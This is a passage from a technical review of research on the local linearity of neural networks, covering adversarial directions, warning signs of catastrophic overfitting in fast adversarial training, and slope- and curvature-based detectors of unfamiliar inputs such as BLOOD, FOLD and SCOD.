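Cosine similarity here compares whole outputs, not changes in output, which makes α hard to interpret. In a direction with almost no slope, the tangent predicts almost no change, so a high similarity means only that the output has changed little relative to its size. For example, if a network returns (10, x²), the similarity starting from x = 0 stays above 0.95 out to x = 1.8. If the first output is 100 instead of 10, the similarity stays above that level out to x = 5.7, although both functions bend equally. Training may have raised α partly by making the hidden layer's output larger. Comparing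 changes in output would avoid this problem.

Attackers usually construct adversarial examples by following the gradient of the loss. In *Neural Expansion*, the same network's five most sensitive directions often contained 80–95% of this gradient, but typically only 20–40% of the difference between two natural images. Attacks therefore move mostly in the directions where the tangent approximation failed soonest.

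### ExactLine and adversarial directions

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, describe ExactLine, an algorithm that finds every linear piece along a line between two inputs. An affine layer maps a straight line to a straight line, so it adds no breakpoints. At a ReLU layer, each unit's input changes at a constant rate along the line, so the algorithm can calculate exactly where that input crosses zero.

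The paper's example is a toy network that scores a loan application from the applicant's age and income. Along the line from age 20 with an income of $30,000 to age 30 with an income of $50,000, the first unit's input rises from −1 to 2, crossing zero a third of the way along. The second unit's input falls from 4 to −2, crossing zero two thirds of the way along. These crossings divide the line into three pieces. For a deeper network, the algorithm repeats the calculation at the next layer within each piece. It often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units, because it examines a line instead of the whole input space.

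Between an all-black image and a CIFAR-10 image, the line crossed an average of 2,583 pieces in the smallest of three networks and 14,065 in the largest. Yet sampling the gradient at about 92 points in the smallest network and 223 in the largest was enough to estimate its average along the line to within 5%. This fits Gamba and colleagues' argument that many regions are nearly alike, although few samples would also suffice if the regions differed in ways that averaged out.

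Sotoudeh and Thakur then compared adversarial directions with random ones. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ℓ(x)).

The experiment compared two lines from each test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10, one to the image's fast gradient sign method (FGSM) version and one to a version with a random change of equal size. The measure for each line was the number of linear pieces along it divided by its length.

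| Training method | Median ratio, FGSM to random | Middle half of images |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.36 | 0.99 to 1.76 |
| PGD | 1.22 | 0.97 to 1.51 |
| DiffAI | 0.98 | 0.92 to 1.38 |

In the normally trained network, the adversarial direction typically crossed about a third more linear pieces than the random one, though it crossed slightly fewer for roughly a quarter of the images. In the network trained with DiffAI, a method for making networks robust to small input changes, the typical difference was zero.

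Part of the difference could come from steepness. A direction that strongly affects the output usually changes the inputs of many hidden units, and the further those inputs move, the more of them cross zero. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each piece on the way to the FGSM image. The average difference, weighted by the length of the pieces, was over 250%. So the extra pieces reflect changes in the network's slope and are not just subdivisions of one affine function.

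They also found that robustly trained networks had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in input, and the reduction was clearest with DiffAI. They did not determine whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust, robustness reduces the number of pieces, or something else causes both.

### Whether adversarial examples come from too much linearity

These results challenge the well-known proposal by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. In their argument, the FGSM step changes a linear score wᵀx by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so small changes to many pixels add up. With 784 pixels, weights of size 0.01 and a step of 0.1 per pixel, the score changes by 0.78. If the signs of the pixel changes are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by only 0.028.

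Sotoudeh and Thakur read the explanation as assuming that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region, or at least that the gradient stays nearly constant between them. Their measurements contradict both versions, but the attack can succeed without either. Every FGSM image in their comparison changed the network's classification, so the gradient at the original image still pointed in a harmful direction, even though it poorly predicted the slope further along.

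The arithmetic for the linear score also holds regardless of how deeper networks behave. A linear classifier with many inputs has adversarial examples, and its distance from linearity is zero at all of them, so an input can be adversarial without high bending.

A measure that Qin and colleagues proposed in 2019 helps to reconcile the two sides. It is the largest Taylor remainder of the loss within a given distance of x:

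γ(x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|,

where the maximum is over all steps δ that change no pixel by more than ε. By the triangle inequality, no such step can change the loss by more than

ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ + γ(x),

where ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. The first term is the linear effect that Goodfellow and colleagues described, and the second is the most that bending can add. A network is safe from small changes if both terms are small. Robust training can thus make a network more linear and less vulnerable at the same time, provided that it also keeps the slope gentle.

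Using γ as a runtime score involves the usual difficulty of finding the worst step. The loss also depends on the correct label, which is unknown for a new input, so a monitor would have to use the predicted class instead.

### Catastrophic overfitting as a loss of linearity

Local linearity has a more direct use as a warning during training. Adversarial training makes a network robust by attacking each batch of training images and teaching the network to classify the altered versions correctly. The standard attack, PGD, takes several gradient steps and requires a lot of computation. Replacing it with a single FGSM step requires much less, but sometimes leads to catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to PGD suddenly falls to nearly zero while the network still resists the single-step attack.

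A single step finds the worst nearby image only if the loss is close to linear over the whole step. If the loss rises and then falls again, the step can jump over the peak. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a network trained with FGSM steps of 8/255 per pixel. After the collapse, the network's accuracy was unexpectedly high against FGSM steps of 6/255 but dropped sharply for steps of 2/255, because it had adapted only to the far end of the steps used in training.

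In 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed tracking gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the loss gradients at an input and at a random nearby point. They also proposed GradAlign, a training penalty that keeps this alignment high. Teymourian and colleagues introduced PertAlign, a version that takes less computation. It compares the gradient used to construct the attack with the gradient at the attacked image. Training already requires both gradients, so comparing them adds almost no computation.

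For a small step αv, the gradient changes from g to about g + αHv, where H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input. Only the part of Hv perpendicular to g turns the gradient, by an angle of about α‖(Hv)⊥‖/‖g‖. Since the cosine of a small angle is one minus half its square,

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) · ‖(Hv)⊥‖² / ‖g‖².

PertAlign therefore measures curvature relative to slope, but it does not detect changes in the gradient's length. One advantage is that in a two-class model with linear logits, the alignment is exactly 1 despite the curvature that softmax adds, because the gradient always points along the same line.

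### How early the warning comes

In an FGSM training run on CIFAR-10, both alignment measures began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy against FGSM and accuracy against PGD visibly diverged. Teymourian and colleagues also plotted the nonlinearity measure from ELLE, a training method that penalises departures of the loss from local linearity. It is the most direct measure of distance from linearity in the comparison, but it reacted later than the two alignment measures.

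In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) found a longer warning with a related measure, the cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack. If the loss were linear, the two attacks would point the same way. In three runs on CIFAR-10, the similarity first fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. Robustness to a ten-step PGD attack then collapsed over about 75 batches. None of the statistics Pan recorded once per epoch gave a consistent warning, so anyone who relies on this signal has to measure it far more often than is usual in training logs.

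*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports another early sign. Before the collapse, the attack lowered the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. An FGSM step always raises a linear loss unless the gradient is zero, so each of these abnormal examples is direct evidence that the loss bends within the step. However, in Teymourian and colleagues' run, the share of such examples in each batch also changed later than gradient alignment did.

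### Whether the loss of linearity causes the collapse

The order of events is consistent with a causal role, and experiments that change the training procedure give stronger evidence. Teymourian and colleagues' training method, SORA, estimates how much of the loss's slope along the attack direction remains at the end of the step. If the loss were linear, all of it would remain. When the estimate falls, SORA takes shorter steps, which consistently prevented the collapse across their datasets and architectures.

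Penalties on nonlinearity have had more mixed results. Pan's table lists benchmark figures for robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with standard deviations across runs. The methods in the table use single-step attacks, and N-AAER penalises abnormal examples.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 16.6 ± 0.5% | 14.9 ± 3.8% |
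| GradAlign | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 25.4 ± 0.1% | 17.9 ± 0.2% |
| ELLE | 32.5 ± 25.3% | 21.2 ± 2.4% | 18.8 ± 0.2% |
| N-AAER | 47.4 ± 0.2% | 22.7 ± 1.2% | 8.7 ± 11.7% |

The benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best validation robustness from each run, so the plain FGSM figures probably come from before the collapse. GradAlign beat them on all three datasets, with little variation. ELLE and N-AAER each worked well on some datasets, but their results varied hugely on one dataset, which suggests that some runs failed. Penalising lost linearity evidently helps, but not every way of measuring it protects reliably.

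Pan offers a different account of the cause. He compared the network's weights during the collapse with their moving average, which remained robust. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but destroyed 69–77% of the robustness. The training loss therefore does almost nothing to prevent this drift. On this account, the weights drift into a region where the loss bends sharply around each image, and the falling alignment is an early symptom. Resetting the weights to their average at a fixed epoch, without any detector, rescued a run that would otherwise have collapsed. This supports Pan's account, but the loss of linearity could still be a cause, because the reset presumably restores linearity too.

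Other recent explanations hardly mention linearity. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger pattern. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes the collapse partly to the network forgetting features that several classes share. Its evidence comes only from epoch 10, the best checkpoint and a checkpoint after the collapse, which are too few to show what happened first. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that the concentration of the gradient across pixels changes sharply as the collapse begins. These accounts are compatible with a loss of linearity, since a network that responds specially to the attack pattern has to bend somewhere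 between the clean and the attacked image.

The evidence best supports the view that linearity along the attack direction declines shortly before the collapse, and that acting on the decline can prevent the collapse. The cause of the decline is less certain.

Even so, Pan's own safeguard monitors robustness rather than linearity. It measures PGD robustness on held-out images after every epoch and resets the weights when this falls more than 8 percentage points below its best value. Healthy runs never dipped by more than 6.5 points, and every collapse began with a dip of at least 9.6. In one run, the 8-point threshold led to a final robust accuracy of 50.6%, while a 10-point threshold triggered the reset one epoch later and the run ended at 7.9%. Robustness can be tested directly during training by attacking labelled images, but a monitor in operation has no labels.

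Catastrophic overfitting also shows that strong local bending does not necessarily mean wrong answers. In Pan's experiment, the network became much less linear around ordinary images as its robustness fell from 44% to 11%, but its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The first images to lose their robustness tended to be those on which the correct class already had the smallest lead over the others. A monitor that measured only this lead would therefore capture some of the same information about which inputs are fragile.

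### Comparing inputs instead of directions

Most of these experiments hold the images fixed and vary the direction, the training method or the stage of training, whereas a monitor must compare different inputs to one fixed network. The ExactLine ratio, for example, describes a line that starts at the clean image, so an operator who receives only the altered image cannot draw it. The ratio also does not show whether the network bends unusually in all directions around the altered image. Testing that would require applying the same local measure around clean and altered images and computing an AUROC.

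*Neural Expansion* includes a small comparison between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For each new image, it draws straight lines to it from training images of the predicted class and records the share of lines along which the prediction never changes. This share, called ray coverage, was about 89% for MNIST test digits and about 10% for 500 CIFAR-10 pictures converted to greyscale and shrunk to the same size.

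Ray coverage measures changes of class, but it is closely related to linearity. If a classifier's logits are affine, each class occupies a convex region, so a line between two inputs of the same class never leaves that class. Coverage would then be 100% for every input, even unfamiliar ones, as long as the classifier labels the training images correctly. The low figure for the CIFAR-10 pictures therefore means that the network's logits bend somewhere between the digits and the pictures. But the bending could be far from the picture. A longer line also has more chances to cross into another class, so distance from the training images might separate the two datasets just as well.

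The same score gave inconsistent results on adversarial examples. On the MNIST network, altered digits that fooled the classifier had coverage of 91–95%, compared with 84–87% for those that did not. On a CIFAR-10 network the order was reversed, with 40–58% for images that fooled it and 64–69% for the others. An alarm for low coverage would therefore tend to flag successful attacks on the CIFAR-10 network but miss them on the MNIST network.

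## Detecting unfamiliar inputs by slope and curvature

OOD detectors compare how one fixed network responds to different inputs, as a monitor must. Several published detectors use derivatives of the network or its loss, and their AUROCs show how well such scores work. Most of these detectors measure slope or loss curvature, so their results are only indirect evidence about distance from linearity.

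### BLOOD scores the slope between layers

Jelenić and colleagues' detector, BLOOD (Between Layer Out-Of-Distribution detection), sums the squared entries of the Jacobian J of the map from one layer's activations to the next layer's. One version averages this sum over all layers, and the other uses only the last map, which outputs the logits. A high score counts as evidence that the input is OOD.

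BLOOD's estimate of this sum from random vectors v and w works because their entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1:

E[(wᵀJv)²] = E[‖Jv‖²] = sum of the squared entries of J.

To prove this, we first average over w with v fixed. This leaves ‖Jv‖², because each product of two different entries of w averages to zero and each squared entry averages to one. Averaging over v then gives the sum of the squared entries of J for the same reason.

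The estimate is noisy. With Gaussian vectors, one draw has a variance of 2‖J‖⁴ + 6 tr((JᵀJ)²), where ‖J‖² is the sum being estimated. The average of BLOOD's 50 draws therefore has a relative error of 20% to 40%, which is largest when J responds mainly to one direction. Dropping w and averaging ‖Jv‖² would reduce the error to at most 20%. Jelenić and colleagues point out that this simpler estimator has less variance, and the differentiation method they use already produces the whole vector Jv.

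The BLOOD experiments used two language models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, fine-tuned on eight text classification datasets. The OOD texts came from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a large and varied corpus. The table gives AUROC in per cent for the last-step version of BLOOD, averaged over five training runs. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is a standard baseline that flags an input when the classifier's top class has a low probability. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's representation is from the nearest class of training examples, relative to the spread of the training data.

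| Training data | ELECTRA: BLOOD | MSP | Mahalanobis | RoBERTa: BLOOD | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film review sentiment) | 78.1 | 73.8 | 78.9 | 72.8 | 71.7 | 85.4 |
| SUBJ (subjective or objective) | 77.4 | 78.2 | 81.6 | 74.7 | 74.6 | 93.5 |
| AG News (news topic) | 80.3 | 76.8 | 86.1 | 62.0 | 73.6 | 82.6 |
| TREC (type of question) | 98.9 | 97.3 | 97.5 | 95.3 | 96.2 | 96.7 |
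| BigPatent (patent category) | 96.7 | 78.6 | 98.3 | 89.5 | 70.2 | 97.4 |
| AmazonReviews (product category) | 91.7 | 87.7 | 95.5 | 93.2 | 89.1 | 98.4 |
| MovieGenre (film genre) | 90.6 | 73.8 | 93.0 | 85.2 | 75.0 | 95.1 |
| 20NewsGroups (discussion topic) | 82.5 | 76.5 | 89.1 | 72.0 | 77.5 | 90.7 |

Jelenić and colleagues compared BLOOD with six baselines that need no training data. The last-step version of BLOOD beat all six on seven datasets with ELECTRA but on only three with RoBERTa. BLOOD's largest lead over MSP with ELECTRA was on BigPatent, where it reached 96.7% against MSP's 78.6%. With RoBERTa, it fell well below MSP on AG News and 20NewsGroups. MSP is a weak baseline on some of these datasets. On BigPatent with RoBERTa, BLOOD led MSP by 19 points, but it led the energy score, which is computed from the logits alone and reached 85.8%, by only 4.

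On SST-2 with RoBERTa, BLOOD's AUROC also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points compared with 1.4 for MSP. An operator deploys only one trained network, and detection on that network could be worse than the five-run average suggests.

Mahalanobis distance beat BLOOD in 15 of the 16 comparisons. But it needs the training data, while BLOOD needs only the network's weights, so BLOOD can be used on models that someone else trained on private data. On this evidence, an operator who has the training data would have little reason to choose BLOOD's slope measure.

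### Easier tasks and milder shifts

Jelenić and colleagues then reduced three of the datasets to two classes each. On BigPatent with ELECTRA, BLOOD fell from 96.7% to 71.7%, while MSP rose from 78.6% to 93.2%. The effect was much weaker elsewhere. On AmazonReviews with RoBERTa, BLOOD fell from 93.2% to 88.2%, and on MovieGenre with ELECTRA, BLOOD rose slightly.

They suggest that a hard task forces training to change the network more, which makes the network steeper around OOD texts. To test this, they measured how far fine-tuning had moved each text's last-layer representation. For RoBERTa on the full BigPatent task, a random ID text's representation had moved further than a random OOD text's only 40% of the time. On the two-class version the figure was 84%, so fine-tuning had moved the OOD texts relatively little. The explanation fits ELECTRA less well. ELECTRA's figure was already 83%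 on the full task and rose only to 95% on the two-class version, yet it had the larger drop in AUROC.

Texts from an unrelated corpus are fairly easy to detect, so the researchers also tested two milder kinds of shift. For semantic shift, they trained on half of the 20NewsGroups topics and treated the other half as OOD. BLOOD scored lower than MSP, with 61.6% against 69.5% on RoBERTa and 62.5% against 63.2% on ELECTRA. For background shift, they trained on the sentiment of film reviews and treated Yelp reviews as OOD. BLOOD scored higher than both MSP and Mahalanobis distance on this test. On RoBERTa it reached 62.7%, compared with 54.3% for MSP and 59.4% for Mahalanobis distance. On ELECTRA it reached 59.4%, compared with 43.0% and 39.3%.

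The result on background shift would not help an operator anticipate errors, because both models classified the Yelp reviews more accurately than the film reviews. ELECTRA's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 95% on Yelp and 89% on films. MSP fell below chance because the model was rightly more confident on Yelp, and BLOOD would have flagged the Yelp reviews more often, although the model classified them better.

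### What a difference in slope implies

An affine layer has the same Jacobian everywhere, so it would give every input the same BLOOD score, apart from estimation noise. An AUROC reliably different from 50% therefore means the layer is nonlinear somewhere across the inputs tested. BLOOD's results support the hypothesis in this limited sense, because they show that some networks have a systematically different slope on unfamiliar inputs.

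The image experiments with BLOOD may include an example of the affine case. Jelenić and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, ResNet34 and ResNet50, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In six of eight tests, the last-step score had an AUROC between 49.5% and 50.5%. A ResNet normally ends in a single affine layer, and an AUROC near 50% would be expected if the score covered only that layer. But this cannot explain the other two tests, in which ResNet34 had AUROCs of 14% and 24% on images for diagnosing crop disease. Jelenić and colleagues instead attribute the poor results to these networks learning more in their lower layers. The version of BLOOD that averages over all layers did better, with AUROCs of 78% to 87%.

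However, a difference in slope between two inputs does not show where the function bends. A ReLU unit has slope 0 at −5 and slope 1 at 5, so BLOOD would score these inputs differently even though the unit is exactly linear around both. BLOOD can also miss nonlinearity. The function |x| bends at 0, but its slope is −1 or 1 everywhere else, so BLOOD gives every input except 0 the same score of 1.

Slope can also be a proxy for simpler quantities, such as activation size. A tanh unit has slope 1 when its input is 0 and slope 0.07 when its input is 2. If familiar texts give such units inputs far from 0 and unfamiliar texts give them inputs near 0, the unfamiliar texts will get higher scores, but activation size would also distinguish the two. The BLOOD experiments do not rule this out, because their baselines do not include activation size.

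### The slope of a denoiser

Diffusion models generate images using a denoiser, a network that estimates a clean image from a noisy one. *DUO* (2026) derives an out-of-distribution (OOD) score from the largest eigenvalues of JᵀJ, where J is the denoiser's Jacobian. For an ideal denoiser, J is proportional to the covariance of the clean images that could have produced the noisy input, so the denoiser is steep where very different clean images are plausible. *DUO* analyzes a simplified model in which OOD inputs are more ambiguous between two branches of the in-distribution (ID) data, and proves that they get higher average scores there.

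Suppose a one-dimensional clean value is −1 or 1 with equal probability and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The ideal denoiser is then tanh(4x), with slope 4(1 − tanh²(4x)). The slope is 4 at x = 0, halfway between the familiar values, and 0.005 at the familiar value 1. At x = 3, well outside the data, it is less than a billionth. A monitor that treats a steep slope as a warning would therefore flag the input at x = 0 but miss the one at x = 3. If the clean values were Gaussian, the ideal denoiser would be affine, with the same slope at every input.

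Another detection score, for diffusion models, also uses "curvature" to mean a slope. These models can output the gradient of the log-density of the data, which is itself called the score. The curvature of the log-density is the slope of the network that outputs this gradient. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a ratio of the gradient and the curvature, which takes a consistent value on ID data and departs from it on OOD data. For Gaussian data the gradient is exactly affine, so the ratio can depart from that value even if the network has no nonlinearity.

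### Loss curvature in the weights

Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how sharply a classifier's loss bends when its weights change with the images held fixed. The table gives the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the average loss, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. For the CIFAR networks, the near-OOD images show objects similar to those in training, and the far-OOD images include digits, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the images are split into near and far by how hard they are to detect.

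| Training data | ID | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 203 | 1,228 | 3,417 |
| CIFAR-100 | 317 | 682 | 2,348 |
| ImageNet-1K | 702 | 1,171 | 1,972 |

On CIFAR-10, the loss was about six times as curved for near-OOD images as for ID images, and 17 times as curved for far-OOD images. The trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature over all directions, was also higher for OOD data. But on CIFAR-100 it was nearly the same for near-OOD and far-OOD images (25,447 and 26,034). When the trace was plotted for individual images, ID images again clustered at low values.

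These large differences concern the weights and may have little to do with the inputs, as a classifier with one weight shows. Let the logit be wx with w = 1, and let p be the probability of the favoured class. The loss has curvature x²p(1 − p) with respect to the weight and w²p(1 − p) with respect to the input. Between x = 1 and x = 2, the curvature in the weight rises from 0.20 to 0.42, while the curvature in the input falls from 0.20 to 0.10. Both change even though the logit is linear in x.

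In a full network with logits zₖ, the Hessian of the loss ℓ with respect to the weights θ has two parts:

∇²ℓ = Gᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)G + Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂zₖ) ∇²zₖ.

Here G is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the weights, and p is the vector of class probabilities. The first part can be large because the prediction is uncertain or because the logits respond strongly to the weights. The second part reflects how the logits curve as the weights change. Either part can be large even when the logits are exactly affine in the input.

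### FOLD and the curvature of softmax

The full Hessian is too expensive to compute for every input, so Park and colleagues built their detector, FOLD, on a much smaller matrix. They use the features h that enter the classifier's last layer, whose logits are z = Wh + c. Instead of a loss that needs a correct label, they use the log-sum-exp function

L(z) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ).

The derivative of L with respect to zₖ is exp(zₖ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is the softmax probability pₖ. Differentiating pₖ again gives pₖ(1 − pₖ) with respect to its own logit and −pₖpⱼ with respect to any other logit zⱼ. The Hessian with respect to the logits is therefore diag(p) − ppᵀ. A step u in the features changes the logits by exactly Wu, so the Hessian with respect to the features is

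∇²L = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W.

In general, the chain rule adds a term for the curvature of the logits, but that term is zero here because the map from features to logits is affine. All of the measured curvature therefore comes from log-sum-exp. Singla and colleagues' formula for the curvature of the loss with respect to the inputs has the same form and also comes from log-sum-exp.

FOLD's score is the trace of this matrix, which simplifies to

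½ Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢpⱼ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²,

where wᵢ is the row of W for class i. The rows are fixed after training, so the score depends on the input only through the predicted probabilities. With two classes it is p(1 − p)‖w₁ − w₂‖² and ranks inputs exactly as MSP does. With more classes it also depends on which classes compete. An input that the network finds equally likely to be a cat or a truck will score higher than one it finds equally likely to be a cat or a dog, if the rows for cat and truck are further apart.

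Park and colleagues tested how much the information in W contributes by comparing the full trace with the trace of diag(p) − ppᵀ, which ignores W. On CIFAR-10, both had an AUROC of 92.5%. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, including W raised the AUROC from 86.4% to 88.7%.

### Where FOLD's gains come from

A long feature vector makes the logits large and the prediction nearly certain, which pushes the softmax curvature towards zero. FOLD therefore divides h by ‖h‖^α, with α between 0 and 1, before computing the probabilities. This adjustment also improves MSP. The table gives AUROC and FPR95 in per cent, with full normalisation (α = 1) for CIFAR-10 and partial normalisation for ImageNet-200.

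| Score | CIFAR-10, original features | CIFAR-10, normalised | ImageNet-200, original features | ImageNet-200, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.8 / 37.2 | 92.0 / 27.8 | 87.4 / 43.2 | 88.3 / 40.6 |
| FOLD | 89.7 / 51.4 | 92.5 / 29.4 | 87.8 / 44.1 | 88.7 / 40.2 |

Without normalisation, FOLD is no better than MSP on CIFAR-10 and much worse by FPR95. With it, FOLD beats MSP by less than half a point of AUROC on both datasets, but MSP still has the lower FPR95 on CIFAR-10. Most of the improvement therefore comes from normalisation, and curvature adds little to an ordinary uncertainty score.

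Across four benchmarks, FOLD averaged an AUROC of 87.2% and an FPR95 of 42.4%, compared with 86.3% and 42.4% for the best baselines. The paper's larger headline gains, 1.63 points of AUROC and 2.30 points of FPR95, come from combining FOLD with ReAct, an earlier method that caps unusually large activations.

These results also depend on a good choice of α, which Park and colleagues selected using a separate set of OOD images. On ImageNet-200, full normalisation would have reduced FOLD's AUROC to 62.2%. Another version, AutoFOLD, needs no OOD images. It simulates unfamiliar inputs by deleting the correct class's logit from ID examples, then picks the α that best separates the altered examples from the originals. Its average AUROC was 86.2%, about the same as ReAct alone.

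The trace of the feature Hessian does not always rise with unfamiliarity either. On CIFAR-100 it averaged 0.55 for ID images, 1.39 for near-OOD images and 1.26 for far-OOD images. Both OOD averages are above the ID average, so an alarm could still treat a high trace as a sign of unfamiliar input. But MNIST digits scored lower than CIFAR-10 photographs, which look much more like the training data.

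Park and colleagues support FOLD with a theorem about two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ. OOD features come from the same two clusters after a rotation and a scaling by c. They prove that the OOD features have the higher expected trace if their clusters are, on average, no further from the decision boundary than the ID clusters. If c is 2 and there is no rotation, the condition fails and the ID features have the higher expected trace. The theorem therefore covers unfamiliar inputs that make the classifier less certain, which MSP can already detect. It doesn't cover the confident predictions that ReLU classifiers make far from their training data.

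### SCOD linearises the network in its weights

A different group of detectors uses a linear approximation without measuring its error. Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, start from the observation that many settings of the weights would fit the training data about equally well. If those settings disagree about a new input, the training data have not determined the answer. Their detector, SCOD, estimates the disagreement by replacing the network with its tangent in the weights:

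f(x, w + δ) ≈ f(x, w) + g(x)ᵀδ.

Here w is the vector of trained weights, δ is a small change to them, and g(x) is the gradient of a single output with respect to the weights. For regression with unit noise, SCOD's score is g(x)ᵀΣg(x), where

Σ = ½(MF + I/(2ε²))⁻¹.

M is the number of training examples, F is the average of g(x)g(x)ᵀ over them, and ε sets how far the weights could plausibly move without any data. Σ is small in directions where changing the weights would alter the predictions on training inputs, so the score is high when the new input's gradient points in directions that the training gradients hardly cover.

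For the linear model f = wx, the gradient g(x) is x. With 100 training inputs whose mean square is 1, and ε = 1, the score is x²/201, which is 0.005 at x = 1 and 0.50 at x = 10. SCOD can therefore detect a distant input even when the model's distance from linearity is zero everywhere, which no measure of bending could do.

The tangent in the weights is an approximation even for ReLU networks. Sharma and colleagues state that such networks have zero second derivatives with respect to their weights wherever they are differentiable, but this holds only for pairs of weights in the same layer. For example, the function w₂max(0, w₁x) equals w₁w₂x when the unit is active. Raising both weights by 10% then raises the output by 21%, while the tangent predicts 20%. SCOD does not use this linear-approximation error, which would measure nonlinearity in the weights but not in the input.

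F has as many rows and columns as the network has weights, so SCOD keeps only its leading eigenvectors, which it estimates from random projections in one pass over the training data. Sharma and colleagues tested SCOD on six tasks, including wine-quality prediction with a model trained on red wines and tested on white ones. SCOD often matched or beat an ensemble of five separately trained networks. On CIFAR-10, however, the version that used all the layers had an AUROC above 90% but did worse than the entropy of the predicted probabilities. Restricting the calculation to the last layers improved the result.

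*Detecting unusual input to neural networks* (Martin and Elster, 2020) uses a related score, the Fisher form. It measures how fast the predicted probabilities change when the weights move in the direction that makes the prediction more certain. In one test, inverting the green channel of landscape and city photographs cut the network's accuracy from about 80% to 30%. The Fisher form detected the altered photographs with an AUROC of 76%, the same as a five-network ensemble, while entropy reached 63%.

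They also added increasing amounts of noise to a photograph of a street. The Fisher form rose as the noise began to change the predicted class. With more noise, the network assigned almost all the probability to one class, and the Fisher form, the entropy and the ensemble's score all fell towards zero. A monitor with a fixed threshold would have stopped flagging the image when it was least recognisable.

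GradNorm, the detector of Huang and colleagues that gives ID inputs the larger gradients, also works in the weights. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), it typically adds up the absolute entries of a gradient with respect to the last layer's weights. For features h, probabilities p and uniform probabilities u, that gradient is (p − u)hᵀ, so the score is

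(Σₖ |pₖ − uₖ|) · (Σᵢ |hᵢ|).

The GradNorm score is the confidence of the prediction times the size of the features. Both tend to be larger for familiar images, which explains why GradNorm is higher for these images while BLOOD is lower. GradNorm's formula contains no second derivatives and no slope with respect to the input.

### Linear regions and linear subspaces

Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) use linear structure more directly in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, checking whether an input activates the network in a familiar way. For a fully connected ReLU network, they group the training inputs of each class by which units are active, so that each group covers similar linear regions. They then record the range of each monitored activation in each group. A new input's score is the number of its activations that fall outside the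 ranges of the group that fits it best. For convolutional networks, they instead monitor summaries of each channel, such as the share of positions where it is active.

On CIFAR-10, the default version had an AUROC of 94.5% for far-OOD images and 90.7% for near-OOD images. FOLD's results for the same OOD datasets average 93.4% and 90.6%. On CIFAR-100, the bounding boxes reached 88.0% and 77.5%. Boxes built only from the share of active positions had the highest AUROC for far-OOD images on CIFAR-10, at 95.8%, but reached only 72.1% for near-OOD images on CIFAR-100.

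These results suggest that the pattern of active units helps indicate whether an input is familiar, particularly when images differ greatly from the training data. But the score does not measure how much the network's function changes between patterns. Gamba and colleagues found that a network can compute almost the same function in neighbouring regions, so an input can lie in an unfamiliar region even though the network is nearly linear around it.

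PCA reconstruction error measures the error of a linear approximation of the data rather than of the network. PCA finds the low-dimensional flat subspace that best fits the training features, and the score for a new input is the distance of its features from that subspace. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* explains that this error grows with the length of the centred feature vector, which is typically greater for ID inputs, and that this partly hides the difference between ID and OOD inputs. Dividing the error by the length of the feature vector improves the separation. A score based on the network's own linear-approximation error could need a similar correction, because familiar inputs often produce larger logits.

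### Direct tests of linear-approximation error

A limited literature search that included papers from 2025 and 2026 found no detector that scores inputs by the error of a linear approximation to the network, whether measured globally by the residual or locally by, for example, the Taylor remainder. So there is no AUROC to report for a direct test of the hypothesis.

The closest method is that of Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*. It starts from the idea that an OOD image often gets a high logit because a few features happen to match what the network looks for. The method splits the network at an intermediate layer with features F and computes the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to F. It sets to zero the 5% of features with the largest gradients, then calculates how the logits y would change. To avoid running the later layers again, it uses the tangent:

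y′ ≈ y + JΔF,

where J is the Jacobian of the later layers and ΔF is the change in the features. The energy score of y′ decides whether to raise an alarm.

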